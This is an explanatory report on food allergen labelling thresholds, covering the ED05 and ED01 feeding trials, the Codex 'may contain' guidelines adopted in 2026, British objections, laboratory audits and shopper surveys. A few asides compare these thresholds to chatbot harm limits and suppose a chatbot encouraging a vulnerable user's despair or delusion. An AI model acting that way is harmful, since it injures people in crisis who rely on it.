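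Food safety staff can also use the curve in reverse, to predict what share of allergic people will react to a contaminated product. Houben and colleagues give the example of a spice mix that contains 30 mg of milk protein per 100 g. A 20 g serving contains 6 mg of milk protein, enough to cause a reaction in about 9 percent of people with milk allergy. If the laboratory's 30 mg referred to liquid milk instead of milk protein, the serving contains only about 0.2 mg of protein, and no more than 1 percent would be predicted to react.

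### Testing the prediction

Hourihane, Allen and colleagues (2017) tested the predicted ED05 directly in *Peanut Allergen Threshold Study (PATS)*. They gave 378 children with peanut allergy a single biscuit or other food containing 1.5 mg of peanut protein, the ED05 estimated from the 750 earlier patients. In an ordinary challenge, nobody eats that dose as a single portion. The children, whose average age was about 7, attended hospitals in Ireland, Australia and the United States. The researchers invited every suitable child, however severe their past reactions, and about three quarters took part.

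Eight children (2.1 percent) had a reaction that met criteria set in advance. All eight reactions were mild. Four of the children took antihistamines, and none needed epinephrine (adrenaline), the emergency treatment for severe reactions. Another 67 children reported symptoms that nobody could observe, and 58 had slight signs, such as a single sneeze, that fell short of the criteria.

As in the abacavir trial, the measured rate depended heavily on what the researchers counted as a case. The criteria required at least three hives lasting at least five minutes, which excluded 13 of those 58 children, who had one to three hives that faded sooner. Without them, the rate was below the predicted 5 percent. With them, it is 5.5 percent, close to the prediction. Some of the earlier studies behind the prediction may have used less strict criteria.

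The trial had no placebo group, but this matters little because so few children reacted. A more serious concern is that some of the children may not have been allergic, which would have lowered the reaction rate. A food challenge had confirmed the diagnosis in only 27 percent of the Irish children, 11 percent of the Australians and 2.5 percent of the Americans. The rest qualified through their history and skin or blood tests, and the researchers considered them almost certainly allergic. The University of Nebraska's allergy programme, which receives support from more than 80 food companies, funded the trial.

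*Single dose oral challenges to validate eliciting doses in children* (Turner, Bazire and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar trial of cow's milk, which gave patients recruited at four clinics 0.5 mg of milk protein. That dose was the most cautious of the earlier estimates of the milk ED05, which ranged from 0.5 to 13.9 mg. Because it was only about a fifth of the 2.4 mg that Houben and colleagues calculated, the trial can't show that the higher dose is safe.

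### How many reactions are dangerous

An ED05 indicates how many people will react but not how badly. The main worry is anaphylaxis, an allergic reaction that can affect breathing or blood pressure. It ranges from mild to fatal, and most cases resolve without treatment.

In *Using data from food challenges to inform management of consumers* (2021), Patel, Adelman and colleagues combined 19 peanut studies with 3,151 participants, of whom 336 reacted to 5 mg of protein or less. The researchers estimated that 4.5 percent of such reactions were anaphylaxis (confidence interval 1.9 to 10.1 percent). Only about 5 percent of allergic people react to an ED05 dose, so roughly 2.4 of every 1,000 allergic people who eat that dose would have anaphylaxis. At ED01 the figure is about 0.4 per 1,000.

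At a rate of 2.4 per 1,000, the peanut trial would have produced about one case of anaphylaxis among its 378 children. It produced none, which does little to rule out that rate. A trial large enough to confirm that anaphylaxis is this rare would need thousands of allergic children.

A lower dose causes fewer reactions, but they may be no milder. Patel and colleagues estimated that 4.2 percent of reactions to 1 mg or less were anaphylaxis, about the same share as before, although the confidence interval (0.7 to 22.3 percent) is too wide to rule out a difference. The main benefit of setting the limit at ED01 rather than ED05 is therefore that fewer people react.

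Blom, Westerhout and colleagues (2025), in *Symptoms at population Eliciting Doses ≤ED05 for 11 priority allergenic foods*, examined 1,102 challenges with detailed notes on symptoms. They found no severe symptoms at or below ED05. Two patients had severe symptoms at a slightly higher dose, near ED08. One wheezed after eating cashew, and the other had a swollen larynx after eating fish. The paper's title describes symptoms up to ED05 as "mild to moderate", but the researchers also report that three challenges in this range could count as mild anaphylaxis. Both can be true because the researchers graded each symptom separately, while doctors diagnose anaphylaxis from a combination of symptoms. The three cases are about 6 percent of the 53 patients who had an objective reaction in this range, which is close to Patel's estimate. However, the two analyses probably share some patients, and the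 food company Nestec helped fund Blom's.

A person's threshold also changes from one occasion to another. Patel and colleagues studied 534 people who took the peanut test twice. About 71 percent had a second threshold within roughly a factor of three of the first, which is one step in a typical dosing scheme. A few people's thresholds changed as much as a thousandfold. An estimated 2.4 percent of people tolerated 5 mg the first time but reacted to that dose or less the second time, none of them with anaphylaxis.

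The 5 percent who react are therefore partly different people on different days, so over many meals, more than 5 percent may react at least once. A doctor also can't promise a patient who passed one test that the same dose will always be safe.

### Who is missing from the trials

Volunteers are usually in good health on the day of the test. Dua and colleagues postponed the challenge for volunteers with an infection or poorly controlled asthma, and they excluded anyone who had ever had a life-threatening reaction to peanut. Clinics often don't offer challenges to people who have had anaphylaxis. This selection probably distorts estimates of severity more than estimates of the eliciting dose, because an earlier study that Dua and colleagues cite found similar thresholds in people with severe and milder histories.

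Other selection effects make the estimates more cautious. Specialist clinics may see unusually sensitive patients, and many treatment trials accept only people who react to a fairly small dose. *Low-Dose Oral Challenge Test in Pediatric Patients With Peanut Allergy* (Horimukai, Kinoshita and Takahata, 2023) is an extreme example. Of 30 children who had already reacted to 500 mg of peanut, 14 (47 percent) also reacted to 5 mg. The 5 mg dose contains slightly less protein than the biscuit to which only 2.1 percent of Hourihane's children reacted. The 47 percent rate can't be assumed to hold for all allergic children, but it shows how much a result can depend on which patients doctors choose to test.

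Dua and colleagues also tested how lack of sleep and exercise affect the threshold. After the first round of tests, they assigned 100 adults to three further challenges in random order, and 81 completed at least one. The volunteers slept for two hours at most before one challenge and cycled hard for ten minutes after each dose in another. The third was an ordinary challenge for comparison. Lack of sleep and exercise each lowered the average threshold by 45 percent, with confidence intervals from about 21 to 62 percent. The estimated ED01, in cumulative doses, fell from 1.5 mg to 0.5 mg after lack of sleep and to 0.3 mg with exercise.

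*Accidental allergic reactions to food in adolescents and adults*, a review of the causes of such reactions, cites a reanalysis that disputes the importance of this result. The review reports that the drop was well within normal variation in a person's threshold, and that the clinic where the test took place had a larger effect than exercise or lack of sleep. Volunteers in London reacted at lower doses than those in Cambridge, probably because the staff judged symptoms differently.

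The objection is right about the size of the effect. A drop of 45 percent is less than a factor of two, and many people's thresholds ordinarily vary by more than that. But ordinary variation moves some thresholds up and others down, so it doesn't easily explain a lower average in a trial that randomised the order of the tests. Exercise and lack of sleep probably do make people more sensitive. *Risk factors for severe reactions in food allergy*, a review, reports that exercise plays a part in 10 to 20 percent of cases of anaphylaxis caused by food. The fall in ED01 is less certain, because 1 percent of 81 volunteers is less than one person and the figure depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

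Young children may react to lower doses than the pooled figures suggest. Houben and colleagues combined all ages because earlier comparisons either had found no difference between age groups or could not separate one from differences between the studies. According to Patel and colleagues, an expert panel found that children with peanut allergy were more sensitive than adults overall, but not at ED05 or ED10. Most participants in Patel's analysis were between 8 and 18, so it provides little evidence about toddlers.

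### What an AI version would need

A similar trial for a chatbot would need an exposure researchers can measure, a response they can grade, and people from the vulnerable group who consent to take part. Developers can count outputs and control exactly what a volunteer reads, but they have no unit of exposure like the milligram. Reviewers could score outputs for harmfulness, but the right score would depend on who was reading.

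Early signs of harm are harder to find for chatbots than for food. Food reactions usually begin within half an hour, and hives give a doctor the chance to stop the trial before anything worse happens. When a chatbot encourages someone's despair or delusion, the harm may take weeks to appear and may have several other causes. Questionnaires can grade a person's mood, but nobody has shown that a small drop after one conversation predicts a suicide attempt the way a reaction to a small dose of peanut shows an allergy.

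For the worst harms, the third is missing. Parents could reasonably let a child eat a hundredth of a peanut in a hospital with epinephrine at hand, and families in Hourihane's trial reported a better quality of life a month later, whatever the result. Researchers could not ethically give suicidal volunteers increasingly harmful advice to find out when they react. They could ask consenting adults to try different safe responses to low mood, with a clinician present, and measure which ones help. That would help in designing a chatbot, but it would not show how many harmful outputs lead to an injury.

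## How experts chose 5 percent, and who disagreed

The feeding trials produced a curve that predicts what share of allergic people will react to each dose. The curve doesn't show what share is acceptable, so someone has to decide. In 2021 an international committee of 18 experts chose the dose at which 5 percent react. Two years later the British government's toxicology advisers objected that this would allow five times as many reactions as a 1 percent limit. The 5 percent figure still became the international standard in 2026.

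### What the experts wanted to achieve

FAO and WHO set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission to write international food standards. Its labelling committee asked for thresholds below which "the majority of allergic consumers" would not react. Taken literally, that request would have allowed a dose that made 49 percent of them ill. The experts, who came from universities, governments and the food industry, set a stricter aim. According to the summary by FAO/WHO (2021), they wanted to minimise the probability of any clinically relevant objective reaction "to a point where further refinement does not meaningfully reduce health impact".

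This objective contains no number. Two people can accept it, agree about the curve and still choose different doses because they disagree about whether preventing a thousand cases of hives is a meaningful improvement in health.

The committee considered four ways to set a limit. One was to use the smallest amount of an allergen that laboratories can reliably detect. Inspectors could easily enforce this, but the limit would change whenever the tests improved and might have little to do with health. Another, common in toxicology, was to take the highest dose at which no volunteer reacted and divide it by a safety factor, such as 10. This works badly for allergies because some volunteers reacted to the first dose they ate, so the trials had not found a harmless dose to divide.

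The committee preferred to combine the other two approaches, benchmark dose and probabilistic hazard assessment. A *benchmark dose* is the dose that causes a reaction in a chosen share of people, such as 5 percent. *Probabilistic hazard assessment* uses the whole fitted curve to predict how many people will react at any dose. Toxicologists often keep permitted exposure well below a benchmark dose, a gap they call a margin of exposure, but the committee did not use one. A tenfold margin below the peanut ED05 of 2.1 mg would have produced a limit of about 0.2 mg, the same as the ED01. The best defence of omitting the margin is that toxicologists usually need it to allow for differences between laboratory animals and people, or between average and sensitive people, and the allergen curve already describes the sensitive people.

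### Health reasons and practical reasons

The committee then compared ED01 with ED05. In the trial records, every symptom at doses up to ED05 was mild or moderate. At both doses, up to 5 percent of reactions counted as anaphylaxis, but none of these was severe by the World Allergy Organization's definition. The committee knew of no death at or below either dose. It also noted that, overall, food anaphylaxis kills about 1 in 100,000 people with food allergies each year. It concluded that ED05 met the safety objective for all the priority allergens.

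Although reactions are similarly severe at the two doses, there are still several times as many cases of anaphylaxis at ED05, as in the estimates by Patel and colleagues. The health argument for ED05 therefore depends on the absolute number of cases being small.

*Precautionary Allergen Labelling and Allergen Thresholds* (Sudworth, 2024), a paper for the board of the UK's Food Standards Agency (FSA), reports the experts' estimate that the risk of severe anaphylaxis is less than 1 in 60,000 exposures of allergic people at ED05 and less than 1 in 350,000 at ED01. The experts put the risk of death at ED05 at less than 1 in a million, and no greater than at ED01. The comparison of deaths is hard to accept as it stands, because if ED05 causes severe anaphylaxis more often, it should also cause more deaths, even if both numbers are too small to measure. The trials included only a few thousand patients,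 which is too few to confirm a risk of one in a million.

The Committee on Toxicity's *Assessment of the Codex report on food allergen thresholds* (2023), the British review that objected to ED05, found that the experts' main justifications appeared to be practical ones about laboratories and labels. The first is that a limit is hard to enforce if nobody can measure it. At ED01, a 250 g ready meal could contain only 0.2 mg of peanut protein without a warning, which is less than one part per million. Even at ED05, according to Sudworth, laboratories can test for milk, egg, peanut and several other allergens only in certain foods, and they have poor methods or none for mustard and celery. Testing costs about £55 to £141 per sample.

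The other practical reason is that a stricter limit would put "may contain" warnings on more products. People with allergies would have fewer foods to choose from, and some might stop believing the warnings. This reason is also partly about health, since someone who ignores every warning will eventually eat a food with a dangerous amount of allergen. How much weight the reason deserves depends on how shoppers respond to the labels.

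The practical and health reasons for ED05 are worth separating because they can change independently. A cheap, sensitive test for every allergen would remove the first practical reason but leave the health argument as it was. Several new reports of severe reactions at 2 mg would weaken the health argument without affecting the practical reasons.

Neither kind of reason favours 5 percent over nearby values. The committee compared ED01 with ED05 and didn't consider ED03 or ED04 in its summary. Blom and colleagues later found two severe reactions near ED08, which is some reason not to go much higher than 5 percent. But the committee could have defended 4 percent with the same evidence.

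### The British objection

The FSA had used ED01 in its own risk assessments, so it asked the Committee on Toxicity, a group of independent scientists, whether it could safely switch to ED05. The committee agreed that the experts were extremely well qualified and had used the best data available. It also saw no reason to think that British patients differed from those in the trials. Its main objection was to the number of people who would react, which it illustrated with a hypothetical product.

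Suppose UK shops sell one million water ices (ice lollies) that accidentally contain traces of milk, and only children eat them. Since 2 to 3 percent of children have a milk allergy, 20,000 to 30,000 allergic children eat one. The product has no warning because the milk does not exceed the limit. For simplicity, the reviewers assumed that every water ice contains exactly the amount allowed.

| | Limit at ED01 (0.2 mg of milk protein) | Limit at ED05 (2 mg) |
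|---|---|---|
| Allergic children who eat one | 20,000–30,000 | 20,000–30,000 |
| Children who may have an objective reaction | 200–300 | 1,000–1,500 |
| Children who may have anaphylaxis | 10–15 | 50–75 |

The last row assumes that 5 percent of reactions are anaphylaxis, the top of the experts' range. The totals are also high because they assume that every water ice contains the full amount. Contamination is often patchy, and a product that is allowed to contain some milk may contain none. If one water ice in a hundred contained 2 mg and the rest contained none, only 10 to 15 children would react, and probably at most one would have anaphylaxis.

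A defender of ED05 could use the same example to point out that, at the experts' rate of less than 1 in 60,000, we would expect less than half a case of *severe* anaphylaxis among the 30,000 allergic children, even if every water ice contained 2 mg. The Committee on Toxicity counted every child with anaphylaxis, while the FAO/WHO experts gave most weight to how severe it was. Both calculations are sound, but the two groups disagree about whether 40 to 60 extra cases of mostly treatable anaphylaxis, and about a thousand extra cases of hives or vomiting, are a meaningful loss of health.

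The reviewers also pointed to young children with milk allergy as a more sensitive subgroup. The FAO/WHO report mentions unpublished data from EuroPrevall, a European research project on food allergy, in which the youngest children with milk allergy, up to about three and a half years old, had a considerably lower ED10 than older children. The experts still used the curve for all ages, arguing that young children are relatively protected from severe outcomes and that it is easier to control what they eat.

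The Committee on Toxicity found this argument questionable, because milk is the most common cause of fatal anaphylaxis in British schoolchildren. Deaths at school age don't directly disprove a claim about toddlers. But the experts' second point fails for a product like a water ice, since a parent can't control a dose of milk that the label doesn't mention. The reviewers warned that the totals in their example could be higher if many of the children were young.

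A limit that allows 5 percent of all allergic people to react may allow a much larger share of toddlers to, and nobody would notice from the average. Similarly, an AI developer who set a harm limit for users in a mental health crisis could miss a higher rate of harm among the teenagers in that group.

The reviewers also complained that they could not validate the experts' conclusions without the full evidence, according to Sudworth. The FAO/WHO report contained neither the raw data nor graphs showing how well the curves fitted, and it did not analyse what the wide confidence intervals meant for its recommendations. It relied heavily on two papers by members of the committee, including Houben, Baumert and Remington. This is hard to avoid when two research groups hold most of the field's data, but it makes outside checks more important.

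They also thought the trials gave too little information about ordinary life, where people may be tired, ill or exercising. Dua and colleagues had tested exercise and lack of sleep separately. In questionnaires the reviewers cite, almost half of the reported reactions involved more than one such factor.

The reviewers thought that British laboratories could already measure some allergens at ED01, and that manufacturers can assess contamination without testing the finished food. They preferred ED01 where suitable tests exist, but accepted that the final decision should also take account of testing, consumer choice and the overuse of warnings.

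Their report states its central conclusion in a weaker and a stronger form. Paragraph 14 says there is insufficient evidence to show that using ED05 instead of ED01 "would not significantly impact on public health", which means that nobody has proved the change safe. Paragraph 17 makes the stronger claim that the available evidence demonstrates that the change *would* have a significant impact. The rest of the report supports only the weaker claim. Paragraph 12 is consistent with paragraph 14, and the water-ice example is a calculation from assumed rates, not a record of children who fell ill. Sudworth's summary for the FSA board used the weaker version.

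Sudworth also noticed that neither review compared ED01 or ED05 with the existing British system, in which the law sets no threshold and each company decides when to warn. A consistent ED05 limit might make shoppers safer or less safe, depending on what companies do now. Many large retailers already insist on tighter limits than ED05, while some small manufacturers rely on whatever their suppliers tell them.

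### From a dose to a concentration

A reference dose is an amount of protein that a person eats on one occasion. A food company needs a concentration to compare with its test results. It gets one, the action level, by dividing the reference dose by the amount of food eaten:

action level (mg/kg) = reference dose (mg) ÷ portion (kg).

The reference dose for peanut is 2 mg of protein. If people typically eat 50 g of a snack, the action level is 2 mg ÷ 0.05 kg = 40 mg/kg. For a ready meal eaten in 250 g portions, it is 2 mg ÷ 0.25 kg = 8 mg/kg. A snack with 20 mg/kg of peanut protein would need no warning, but a ready meal with the same concentration would.

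To get the reference doses, the FAO/WHO experts mostly rounded each ED05 down to one significant figure and gave foods with similar values a shared dose. They left milk and sesame open at first and later set both at 2 mg. These are some of the results:

| Allergen | Reference dose (mg of protein) | Action level for 50 g (mg/kg) | Action level for 250 g (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walnut, cashew, almond | 1 | 20 | 4 |
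| Peanut, egg, milk, sesame | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| Hazelnut | 3 | 60 | 12 |
| Fish | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| Shrimp | 200 | 4,000 | 800 |

Rounding made the limits for walnut and cashew less cautious. The Committee on Toxicity pointed out that both doses are higher than the ED05 values they were rounded from.

The action level depends as much on the portion size as on the reference dose. Someone who eats two of the 250 g ready meals, each at the action level, gets 4 mg of peanut protein, which is between the ED05 and the ED10. Sudworth gives the example of a biscuit that may contain less than the reference dose. Most people eat more than one, so the company should base its calculation on a realistic serving. A company that assumed half the real portion would set its action level twice as high as it should be.

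### One limit for every food

A single concentration for all foods would be much simpler. In 2021 Zuberbier and colleagues, writing for the European allergy network GA²LEN, proposed 5 parts per million, or 0.5 mg of protein per 100 g of food. They had searched the medical literature for fatal reactions to small doses. They found only eight deaths in which anyone could estimate how much the person had eaten, none of them from less than 5 mg of protein. At 5 parts per million, a person would have to eat a kilogram of food to reach that dose.

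Turner, Baumert and colleagues (2021), in *Too high, too low*, replied that rare deaths are a poor basis for this kind of policy. Eight cases are fewer than the United Kingdom's deaths from food anaphylaxis in any one year, so the literature must have missed most such deaths. It is also very difficult to work out what someone ate before a fatal reaction, and they cite one death that may have followed a dose below 5 mg. Deaths depend on medical care as well as dose, because good treatment saves people who had dangerous reactions. They add that people with allergies want more than "not to die"; they want to avoid reactions altogether.

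Ten of the people who signed the reply had taken part in the FAO/WHO consultation, which had itself cited the absence of reported deaths at ED05. The reply's criticism applies to that argument too, but the consultation also had symptom records from feeding trials, which can reveal hives and vomiting as well as deaths.

Their other main objection was to ignoring portion size and differences between allergens. With a 250 g portion and a limit of 5 parts per million, up to 12 percent of people with walnut allergy would react, compared with 3 percent for peanut and 0.5 percent for shrimp. The statement in the reply that more than 10 percent would react for most allergens is too strong, because walnut is the only allergen above 10 percent in the reply's own table.

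The proposal was stricter than ED05 for most ordinary portions. For peanut, the two limits are equal at a portion of 400 g, and in smaller portions 5 parts per million allows less peanut than the reference dose. For walnut they are equal at 200 g, and for shrimp at 40 kg. The fixed limit would lead to warnings on spices and seafood products that almost nobody would react to, yet allow enough walnut in a large ready meal to affect more than one in ten people allergic to it. Turner and colleagues feared that many companies would find the limit too difficult to meet and would put a warning on everything.

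Australia and New Zealand had already tried fixed concentrations. Their food industry's Allergen Bureau runs a voluntary scheme called VITAL (Voluntary Incidental Trace Allergen Labelling), which companies use to decide when to warn. According to Turner and colleagues, the first version calculated its concentrations from a portion of 5 g, about a teaspoonful. A 50 g serving could therefore contain ten times the intended amount of allergen without a warning, and a 250 g serving fifty times. Consumers, companies and governments criticised this and doubted the data behind the doses.

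The second and third versions replaced the fixed concentrations with reference doses from fitted curves and with the amount people typically eat. In 2011, the Allergen Bureau formed a scientific panel to advise on this work. The scheme used ED01 until August 2024, when version 4.0 adopted the FAO/WHO doses, which start from ED05. Sudworth reports that the Bureau made the change because ED01 did not meaningfully reduce the risk to health and might limit people's choice of food.

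Moving from 1 percent to 5 percent raised some reference doses more than fivefold. *Reference Doses per Allergen*, a comparison on a vendor's site, lists increases from 0.2 to 2 mg for peanut, from 25 to 200 mg for crustaceans, and from 0.03 to 1 mg for walnut, which is more than thirtyfold. People's thresholds vary so widely that the dose has to be much higher to affect the most sensitive 5 percent than to affect the most sensitive 1 percent.

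VITAL's support for ED05 adds little independent evidence. The Allergen Bureau's *VITAL 4.0 Summary and FAQ* (2024) says that members of its scientific panel also sat on the FAO/WHO consultation. In 2021 the consultation cited experience with VITAL 2.0 and 3.0 as a sign that its own candidate doses were protective. But companies in the scheme were using ED01 at the time, so a good safety record would mostly show that ED01 works. The single-dose peanut trial is better evidence for ED05 because it gave children a dose close to it.

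### The 2026 guidelines

On 7 July 2026 the Codex Commission adopted guidelines on "may contain" labels as an annex to its general labelling standard. A company must first try to prevent contamination and may use a warning only if a scientific assessment finds that some risk remains, according to FAO's *Global food safety standards body Codex agrees on new guidance*. The Kerry Health and Nutrition Institute's *Codex Adopts New Guidance for "May Contains" Labelling* (2026) adds that a company should warn only if contamination exceeds the action level, which is based on the reference doses. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *New global standard for 'may contain' allergen labels* confirms that the threshold is ED05.

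The ban on unnecessary warnings is as important as the limit. A company that puts "may contain nuts" on every product to protect itself from lawsuits would break the guidelines, even though no single warning does any obvious harm. The aim is for shoppers to be able to trust both a warning and its absence.

Two months before the adoption, IUFoST (2026), an international union of food scientists, told the Codex labelling committee that the draft principles restricted warnings but did not require a company to give one when its assessment found a risk. It asked for wording that did both. The objection is strong, because a company that can't meet the limit has a commercial reason to leave the warning off. In many countries, general food safety law already covers part of this gap. In Britain, Sudworth explains, a food that makes someone ill because it lacked a warning may count as unsafe, and the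 authorities can then act against the company.

Following the guidelines also takes skills that many small companies don't have. Sudworth doubted that they could sample their products properly, estimate portions and interpret the results. Delegates at the Codex meeting in May 2026 raised the same problem and asked FAO and WHO for training, according to FAO's *CCFL49 / Spirit of cooperation and respect*.

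Gluten needed separate treatment because, besides people with wheat allergy, it harms people with coeliac disease, a chronic immune disease in which it damages the intestine. An expert consultation in November 2025 recommended a reference dose of 4 mg, which the Allergen Bureau says replaces the earlier 5 mg for wheat. Codex kept its older rule that a food labelled "gluten-free" may contain at most 20 parts per million of gluten.

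The gluten-free rule limits the concentration of gluten in a food, while the reference dose is an amount per serving. BRCGS, a company that sets food safety standards for manufacturers, calculates that at 20 parts per million a 50 g serving contains 1 mg of gluten and a 200 g serving contains 4 mg. A 400 g ready meal at the same concentration would contain 8 mg, twice the reference dose, and still meet the gluten-free limit. The guidelines do not allow a product to carry both a gluten warning and a gluten-free claim.

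A limit per meal also suits coeliac disease less well, because the damage from gluten builds up over months, whereas an allergic reaction usually follows one meal. Someone who eats three meals a day at the reference dose takes in 12 mg a day, but the limit for each meal is the same however often the person eats such food. The Allergen Bureau reports that the experts themselves pointed out the difficulties of chronic exposure and the limits of the data. A cap on harmful outputs per conversation would have the same weakness if a chatbot did its damage over many conversations.

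In October 2026 another group of allergy specialists, a World Allergy Organization panel, backed thresholds in general. Bloom (2026) reported in *The End of "May Contain" Confusion?* that the panel wanted science-based standards for accidental contamination to replace today's confusing labels. The panel's support doesn't settle whether to use ED01 or ED05, since both come from the same science.

### What governments have done

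Codex guidelines are voluntary, and food companies have to follow them only where national law requires it. But the World Trade Organization uses them as a reference in trade disputes, and a country that sets a stricter limit may have to justify it.

In 2016 the research office of the Dutch food safety authority recommended ED01 as a precaution, because little of the underlying data was public. A later draft of the Dutch Ministry of Public Health, Welfare and Sport's *Policy Rule on Precautionary Labelling*, written to take effect on 1 January 2026, used ED05 instead. The ministry openly acknowledges that this change raises the probability of a reaction from 1 to 5 percent and will therefore lead to more allergic reactions. It considers this acceptable because almost all of them will be mild or moderate, because ED01 would leave patients with fewer foods to choose from, and because patient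 organisations agreed.

The Dutch draft also deals with the problem IUFoST raised. Inspectors could act against companies that leave out a necessary warning or add an unnecessary one. As an exception, small artisan producers could warn without showing that contamination exceeds the reference dose, as long as they could show that contamination is possible in practice. The ministry estimated the cost of changing labels at €200,000 for a multinational and €50,000 for a smaller company.

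The United Kingdom took longer to accept ED05. In September 2024 the FSA board "had concerns about the use of ED05", as quoted by the law firm DWF (2025), and asked for more evidence from scientists, businesses and people with allergies. *Maximum Confusion, Minimum Choice* (2025), published by the British allergy charity Natasha's Foundation, reports that the board unanimously supported aligning with Codex in December 2025.

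According to notes by BRC, the British retailers' trade association, the board still considered the evidence on ED05 inconclusive at its December meeting and relied on judgement and on what it had heard from others. Businesses and charities were largely in favour, provided that Codex dealt with gluten. The charities also said that extremely sensitive people remain cautious about the labels. The charities' support partly answers the Committee on Toxicity's complaint that the FAO/WHO report had not considered whether the people affected would find the reactions acceptable, but the question about toddlers and milk needs more data.

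By August 2026, the UK was still exploring how to apply the guidelines, and the European Commission was considering common rules for the EU, according to the Kerry Health and Nutrition Institute. The United States led the Codex working group that drafted the guidelines, but the US Food and Drug Administration had not endorsed any threshold when it asked for public comments that spring, according to the Allergen Bureau. An American company can therefore still put "may contain peanuts" on a product without measuring how much peanut is in it.

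## Label audits, shopper surveys and warning fatigue

Food companies put "may contain" warnings on a large share of packaged food. The review *Precautionary labelling of foods for allergen content* cites surveys that found warnings on 17 percent of more than 20,000 American supermarket products and on 65 percent of 1,355 Australian ones. *Allergens labeling on French processed foods* reports warnings on 39 percent of 17,309 products in France, and on 85 percent of chocolate products. Whether the labels help depends on how often the labelled foods contain the allergen and on what allergic people do when they see the warning.

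### What laboratories found in the food

Manny, La Vieille and colleagues (2021), in *Peanut and hazelnut occurrence as allergens in foodstuffs with precautionary allergen labeling*, tested food on sale in Canada. Of 628 samples with a peanut warning, 31 (5 percent) contained detectable peanut. Of 807 samples with a warning for hazelnut or tree nuts, 78 (10 percent) contained hazelnut. They also tested 234 samples labeled peanut-free and found a trace in one.

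The highest peanut level in food with a warning was 28 mg/kg. A 40 g serving at that level contains 1.1 mg of peanut protein, about half the FAO/WHO reference dose. At that serving size, none of the 628 samples contained enough peanut to justify a warning under the 2026 Codex guidelines, although someone who ate 100 g of the most contaminated one would exceed the dose.

By contrast, hazelnut turned up in 62 of 148 chocolate samples, and one bar contained 2,167 mg/kg. A 40 g serving of that bar has 87 mg of hazelnut protein, enough to cause a reaction in about 24 percent of people with hazelnut allergy. Two other production lots of the same bar contained 9 and 45 mg/kg.

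In Britain, Hirst (2014), in *Survey of allergen advisory labelling and allergen content*, tested two packs each of 508 products, half of them with warnings and half without. The counts in her report give these rates for samples that did not have the allergen as an ingredient:

| Allergen | Detected in samples with a warning | Detected in samples without one |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | 29 of 106 (27 percent) | 10 of 368 (3 percent) |
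| Gluten | 15 of 112 (13 percent) | 18 of 430 (4 percent) |
| Hazelnut | 29 of 456 (6 percent) | 0 of 532 |
| Peanut | 2 of 432 (0.5 percent) | 0 of 518 |

The labels did carry some information, since milk was about ten times as common in samples with a milk warning as in samples without one. But a peanut warning was a false alarm more than 99 times in 100, and more than half of the samples contaminated with gluten had no gluten warning. The worst contamination was milk protein in dark chocolate, at up to 4,400 mg/kg. Less than half a gram of that chocolate would contain the 2 mg reference dose. All the dark chocolate in which Hirst found milk had a warning, so a shopper with a milk allergy who had learned to ignore such labels on biscuits would be taking a serious risk by ignoring them on dark chocolate.

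An earlier American audit found a smaller difference between products with and without warnings. FoodNavigator-USA's *Products carrying “may contain” allergen labels often contaminated, finds study* (2010) reports that 5.3 percent of products with warnings were contaminated, compared with 1.9 percent of those without. Small companies had a much higher contamination rate than large ones (5.1 against 0.75 percent). WholeFoods Magazine's *Food allergens often under labeled* breaks down the 5.3 percent by allergen: 6 of 59 products with a milk warning contained milk, 5 of 112 with a peanut warning contained peanut, and 1 of 57 with an egg warning contained egg.

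A negative test doesn't prove that a warning was needless. Hirst points out that peanut and hazelnut often get into food as fragments, so one pack may contain a piece and the next none. A company that finds a fragment every few months has a good reason to warn. Manny and colleagues partly dealt with this by testing up to five lots of each product. Peanut turned up in only 5 percent of samples, but about 10 percent of products had it in at least one lot. Single tests overstate the share of needless warnings, though probably not by enough to justify most of the peanut labels.

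The absence of a warning is not fully reliable either. In 2025 the British Food Standards Agency tested 205 products that had no warning for the allergen in question and found it in about 12 percent. Most of these were "Dubai-style" pistachio chocolates, which are fashionable and mostly imported. Of the 45 such chocolates tested, 18 contained undeclared peanut, sesame or both. The rate among the other products was about 4 percent, and in an earlier round of sampling the agency had found undeclared allergens in less than 2 percent of 180 foods. Inspectors choose products they expect to have problems, so the 12 percent figure is a poor guide to the rate among the foods people ordinarily buy.

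### What allergic shoppers do

The largest survey, *Food Allergen Labeling and Purchasing Habits in the United States and Canada* (Marchisotto, Harada and colleagues, 2017), covered 6,684 people, most of them caring for an allergic child. 11 percent bought food with a "may contain" label, but 40 percent bought food "manufactured in a facility that also processes" their allergen. People who had experienced a severe reaction were less likely to buy either.

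Later surveys found the same sensitivity to wording. In *Understanding precautionary allergen labeling (PAL) preferences among food allergy stakeholders*, a survey of 3,008 Americans, 85.5 percent never bought products labeled "may contain traces", but 35 percent never bought products whose label said the company used good manufacturing practices to keep ingredients apart in a shared facility. *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices of Consumers on Food Allergy* (Chafei, Diab El Harake and colleagues, 2023) found that among people in Lebanon with an allergy in the household, 17.5 percent always bought products labeled "may contain", 41.6 percent always bought those labeled "may contain traces" and 59.1 percent always bought those labeled "manufactured in a facility".

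These phrases don't form a scale of danger, though shoppers evidently read them as one. Hirst found no relation between the wording and the level of contamination for any of the four allergens. In the Canadian audit, chocolate and baked goods labelled "may contain traces" of nuts had up to 120 mg/kg of hazelnut protein. Yet 37 percent of Marchisotto's respondents thought the warning depended on the amount of allergen present, and 46 percent believed the law required the warning or were unsure.

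*A Survey of Allergic Consumers and Allergists on Precautionary Allergen Labelling* (Graham, Waserman and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed picture of current behaviour. It covers 1,080 Canadians with a food allergy or an allergic child, surveyed in December 2021. Overall, 54 percent had bought products with a warning at least occasionally, but the figure was 43 percent among members of the charity Food Allergy Canada and 80 percent among allergic people from a general consumer panel.

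Charity members make up 72 percent of the weighted sample, so the 54 percent figure is probably too low for allergic Canadians as a whole. The panel may also have included more people with mild allergies, since 42 percent of the panel had no epinephrine prescription, compared with 9 percent of the members. Surveys that recruit through patient groups, as Marchisotto's did, are likely to overstate how careful the public is.

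About a third of Graham's respondents thought the allergen was absent or unlikely to be present and that the company was protecting itself legally. But 53 percent called the warnings very useful, and 45 percent said a product without one might be unsafe. Most were reluctant to buy a food with a known, tiny amount of their allergen, even when assured that it was highly unlikely to harm the vast majority of allergic people. Many therefore accept an unknown amount that they believe is zero but refuse a small, measured amount. A regulator who explains a threshold honestly should expect some resistance for this reason.

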